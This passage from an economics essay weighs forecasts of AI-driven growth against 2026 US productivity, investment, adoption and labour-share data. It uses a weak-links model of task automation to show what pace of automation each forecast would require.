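Davidson and colleagues do treat AI research separately from other research, and they find much faster growth. Growth in their model explodes if the technological and economic loops described in the first section together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

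The implications depend on the bottlenecks. Their related result, that automating 13% of tasks everywhere is enough for an explosion, assumes a σ of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. For lower values of σ, they report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

The result depends heavily on that condition. At σ = 0.3, making 5% of tasks free would raise output by less than 8%, even if everyone who used to do them moved to other tasks. Better software could raise output further by improving people's tools for the other 95%, or by helping to automate them. But if people kept doing that 95% and got no better at it, even infinitely good software would not produce an explosion in six years, or even in sixty. The simulation is therefore best read as showing how strong the feedback could be once the bottlenecks are giving way.

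Growth can accelerate even when automation slows down. This happens in a model of data-driven automation by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, in which growth becomes explosive. Jones and Tonetti's formulas allow a similar result. If machines go from 90% to 95% of all tasks in one decade and from 95% to 98% in the next, automation slows from five percentage points a decade to three. But the share of tasks left for people shrinks by half in the first decade and by 60% in the second. If people move freely to the remaining tasks and the automated ones are nearly free, output rises 2.7-fold in the first decade and 3.7-fold in the second at σ = 0.3.

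### What the forecasts require

Published forecasts run from almost no effect to an economy that doubles every year. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, described earlier, is at the low end, with AI adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices behind that estimate and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, the two rates would raise productivity by 1% and 7% respectively. Acemoglu's total will be low if either the estimate of the tasks affected or the estimate of the savings on each is low.

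The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a middle position. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They think that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but that the effects on GDP will come with long and variable lags.

Moll and Imas contrast this with what people in the AI industry expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. They also point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit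 growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

The weak-links formula shows how fast machines would have to take over tasks for each of these to come true. If the automated tasks are nearly free and everybody moves to the remaining ones, then

share of remaining human tasks automated each year = 1 − (1 + growth rate)^−(1 − σ)

| Growth per year | Who expects it | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
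| 5% | Top of Moll and Imas's baseline | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | Bottom of Amodei's range | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 17% | 12% |
| 100% | Douglas | 38% | 29% |

For comparison, ChatGPT's estimate for the years since 1950 was 1.7%. At σ = 0.3, growth of 5% requires automation at about twice the historical pace, 10% nearly four times, and 30% about ten times. The formula leaves out growth in the workforce and any help AI gives people with the tasks they keep, so the required pace could be somewhat lower. It would be higher if workers were slow to move.

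Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the pace at which machines must take over the remaining tasks by only about a quarter, while the required pace differs by a factor of eleven across the forecasts in the table. So unless σ is close to 1, the differences between these forecasts depend much more on that pace than on σ.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart on this question even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that their disagreement may come less from their views of AI than from their starting assumptions. Someone who starts from 150 years of 2% growth needs much more evidence to expect 30% growth than someone who starts from the recent progress of AI models.

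Jones (2026) takes both starting points seriously. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he says that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links, but that this would take decades. He joined Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. The company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

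Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes research by Jessica Wachter suggesting that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify technology companies' trillion-dollar investment in AI. That increase is a condition for the investment to pay off, so the spending gives no independent reason to expect that it will, although it is sometimes also taken as a forecast. The same article warns that the spending could become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

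The faster forecasts also depend on which work is automated next. If machines took over 17% of the remaining tasks each year and started with office work, the office work would run out in about four years, assuming it makes up half of all tasks. Machines would then have to take over physical work at the same pace. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making at most ten million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, which equals only about 0.3% of the world's workforce. Even if those robots worked around the clock, they would do the work of only about 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the workforce. Growth of 30% could therefore begin before robots were plentiful, but it could not last long without them.

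## What the economic data show so far

The forecasts in the previous section differ widely for the 2030s but much less for 2026. Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's past pattern both imply effects too small to notice yet. Under the productivity J-curve, measured productivity can even fall while firms reorganise. Most people who expect growth above 10% expect it later. National totals therefore can't yet refute many of these views, and predictions about more detailed data are more useful.

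| View | What it predicts by late 2026 | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak links | Large gains in the tasks AI does, small gains in total output | Much faster growth while people still do most tasks |
| Normal delay | Wide but shallow use of AI, with gains mainly at firms that have reorganised | No gains at firms that reorganised years ago |
| Mismeasurement | Large benefits that GDP misses | Corrections too small to matter |
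| Acceleration already under way | Faster productivity growth since 2022, first where people use AI most | A pickup that began before people used AI |

### Output and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government estimate that Axios reported on 25 November. That is how much GDP would grow in a full year if the quarter's pace lasted, which it seldom does. Over the four quarters to September, nonfarm business output rose 2.6%.

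Hours of work hardly rose, so most of that growth was productivity. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour had risen 2.1% over the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, raised that estimate to 2.4% and the annual rate for the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%. That 1.3-point revision is bigger than the entire effect many economists expect from AI, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from one quarter.

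| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. But growth in the latest year was barely above the average since 2019, and almost three years of that period came before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, concludes that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI and that AI's effect on productivity has been small.

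Some economists are more optimistic about the same numbers. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, said that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the curve's "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. In March, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he had changed his mind after a large upward revision and now saw signs of AI in the national data. They may be right, but a return to roughly the post-war average can be explained without a new technology, and the figures since then have not moved far above that average.

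Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations stands out, with a rise of 5.0% over the year. But statisticians calculate these companies' output from their incomes, and their profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. Some of the jump may therefore reflect a profit boom that other measures of output have not matched. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1%.

### Building data centres and using AI

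Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it. To separate this effect from the benefits of AI, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy with and without the boom. Spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment began to rise above its earlier trend in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP.

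The AI build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. The boom in AI shares has raised GDP by about as much, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together they have added about 0.6% to GDP over the nine quarters since the boom began. That is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, so the build-out cannot account for most of America's recent growth.

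The boom may also be displacing other investment. Excluding data centres and their equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. In the model, one reason is that the central bank raises interest rates when demand is already high. Competition for electricians and equipment could be another, though factory building was also declining after a subsidised boom.

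These results come from one model, as Furman stresses, and cover only demand, leaving out anything people produce with AI. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably pass $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. He projects that the whole American AI build-out will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took. Investment on that scale makes it harder to tell how AI is affecting the economy. Liberty Street Economics points out that output can rise because demand is overheating or because the economy can produce more, and that the data can look the same in both cases for years.

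### From single tasks to whole firms

The largest measured gains are in single tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. But when METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks in early 2025, the 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, it had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

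Gains on tasks matter to a firm only if its employees use AI for much of their work. About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the same note. Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Central banks and a university surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said that their businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

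However, *Firm Data on AI*, the paper based on that survey, reports that use was limited, with executives themselves using AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. More than 80% of firms said AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain is lost at this link. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Suppose those tasks take 5.7% of working time, and people get 15% more done in that time, as the support agents did. Total output then rises by about 0.9%, or 0.3 percentage points for each of the three years since ChatGPT. If AI made people 50% more productive in those tasks, total output would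 still rise by less than 3%. The calculation assumes no weak links, so the effect is small simply because people do most of their work without AI.

Studies of firms and workers find gains of about this size or smaller. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found AI use widespread but shallow. The executives reported higher productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than the executives perceived. Some executives may be overestimating the gains, as METR's developers did. But Baslandze and colleagues also find that the gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from lower costs. Some of these gains may not be measurable yet, since a better product can take a while to bring in more sales.

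Denmark has better data than most countries because researchers there can link surveys to government records of each worker's pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, such as accounting and journalism, and linked their answers to these records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. They did not measure output, so workers may have produced more in the same hours for the same pay. The study also predates the AI agents that can now complete long jobs.

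The gains are heavily concentrated by sector. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) cite their own finding that software-producing industries account for about 6% of the American economy outside farming but more than 40% of the acceleration in TFP growth since 2017. The acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, so much of it must come from older software.

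### AI in the national accounts

Bontadini and colleagues also explain why it is hard to see AI spreading to other sectors in the data. If a law firm buys a server, statisticians record an investment. If it pays a monthly fee for AI that runs on a cloud company's server, they treat the fee as a running cost and deduct it from the firm's output. The server counts as the cloud company's capital, even though the law firm uses it. The accounts therefore understate how much capital the law firm uses and overstate what the cloud company's own capital earns. Across the whole economy, the two errors roughly cancel, unless cloud companies earn unusually high profits.

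The share of American income that goes to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the software-producing sector and only modestly elsewhere. When Bontadini and colleagues add firms' payments for cloud services, the gap between the software sector and the rest of the economy appears noticeably smaller. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing, so this is only a rough correction.

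Bontadini and colleagues then estimated how easily firms substitute between inputs, using data on nine industries in 12 countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The elasticity was 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they divided capital into three kinds, every elasticity was below 1. In a simulation where the price of computers and software falls by 10% a year, these inputs' share of income reaches zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. The researchers see this as support for weak links.

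Bontadini and colleagues' other explanation is that firms have not invested enough in reorganising. They treat coordination as a separate task, which firms accomplish through better procedures, training and supplier relations. Digital capital has spread slowly outside the software sector, which fits this explanation, but they infer the missing investment and do not measure it directly.

None of this tests AI itself, because the estimates stop in 2019. In the second period, the price of computers and software fell by only 0.6% a year in the data, so the simulation goes far beyond anything firms had experienced. Like the earlier estimates for capital and labour, these elasticities tend to be higher than σ between tasks, though omitting cloud capital lowers them. They are another sign that σ is below 1 but do little to narrow the range.

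### Cheaper AI and higher spending

The price of AI has fallen much faster than that. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, puts this at four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing.

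Buyers' bills have not fallen as fast as Epoch's measure of AI costs. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch measures the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, not the average price people pay. Many customers move to a better model as soon as one appears. Bontadini and colleagues instead track the prices of leading models. They divide each price by the model's score on a general capability index and find that this adjusted price falls by 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%.

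Meanwhile, spending on AI has grown by roughly 40% or more in about a year. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services brought in $72 billion worldwide in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion, according to Todd.

With a fixed set of tasks, weak links instead predict that AI's share of total spending falls as its price falls. A 13-fold price fall should reduce the share by 83% at σ = 0.3 and by 72% at σ = 0.5. A 40% increase in the share implies a σ of about 1.1. With the slower price fall of 38.5%, the same increase implies a σ of more than 1.5.

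But the set of tasks done by AI changes over time, as it did for computers. Firms now pay for AI to write whole programs, which few of them did in 2024. The figures show that AI readily replaces other ways of doing a task, but not that more programs can make up for a shortage of nurses. A fairer test of weak links would track total spending, on both people and machines, for a task that AI has almost completely taken over, such as translating routine documents. If σ between tasks is low, that spending should shrink as a share of the economy.

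### Labour's falling share of income

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Automation is an obvious possible cause. In the weak-links model, labour's share rises when machines only become cheaper, as in Bontadini and colleagues' simulation, but falls when machines take over new tasks. A falling share could therefore mean that AI is taking over tasks fast enough to outweigh the effect of cheaper machines.

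The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Labour's share of income was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and began its long decline around 2000. Carollo and colleagues find only small and mixed effects of AI on jobs so far, mainly among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. The Danish study found no effect on pay.

Rising profits probably explain more of the recent fall in labour's share of national income. Over the latest four quarters, labour costs per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations fell by 0.8% while profits per unit rose by 18.7%. Market power or workers' weak bargaining position could cause this. AI could also cause it without replacing workers, because companies that sell scarce chips or computing power can earn very high profits with few employees, and labour's share falls as those companies grow.

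Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after consumer inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. If human work were already the bottleneck, we would expect wages to rise at least as fast as productivity. Prices have instead surged for memory chips and other inputs to data centres.

### AI has beaten most forecasts

Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly all forecasters had underestimated AI. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that figure by July.

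Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP by now, so those misses do not mean that growth forecasts were too low as well. Revenue of $100 billion would be only 0.3% of American GDP even if every customer were American. Much of it also replaces other spending, though AI is presumably worth more to customers than they pay for it. If tasks are weak links, improving AI's mathematics adds little to output while something else remains scarce.

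People who underestimated how soon AI would solve research problems may also be underestimating how soon it will run a laboratory or control a robot. Progress on benchmarks gives little direct information about when AI will do either, but it should make us less confident in forecasts that put these abilities decades away.

### Delay, mismeasurement or bottlenecks?

The usual delay in adopting a new technology best explains the modest economy-wide gains so far. The small amount of working time that involves AI is enough to account for a small effect, and executives in several countries also describe limited use. Larger gains are still not guaranteed, since some firms may use AI little because it does little for them.

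Statisticians do mismeasure AI's contribution to GDP, but probably not by enough to hide a boom. Suppose Americans bought all $100 billion of AI services, with consumers buying a third and businesses the rest. If statisticians used Epoch's 13-fold price fall instead of the fall in list prices, which Bontadini and colleagues put at 24.5% a year, GDP growth would be about 0.2 percentage points higher. Nearly all of that would come from the consumer share. The business share would hardly change GDP, because the seller's extra output is also an extra input for the buyer. Free chatbots also have benefits that GDP leaves out, which could be large for their users.

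In the J-curve explanation, hidden output also includes the work firms put into reorganising, which the statistics miss. But there is probably little of this investment to miss so far, given the finding that most firms have not reorganised. The amount missed should grow once reorganisation becomes common, so measured productivity may still dip.

Economy-wide data so far provide almost no evidence of how much weak links will limit growth. The limit becomes visible only after AI has greatly reduced the cost of a large group of tasks. The economy was far from that point when AI was involved in 5.7% of tasks and only assisted with most of them. The limit will probably appear first in software. If programmers soon produce ten times as much software and the companies that use it hardly grow, weak links will be a much more plausible explanation for limited growth than they are today.
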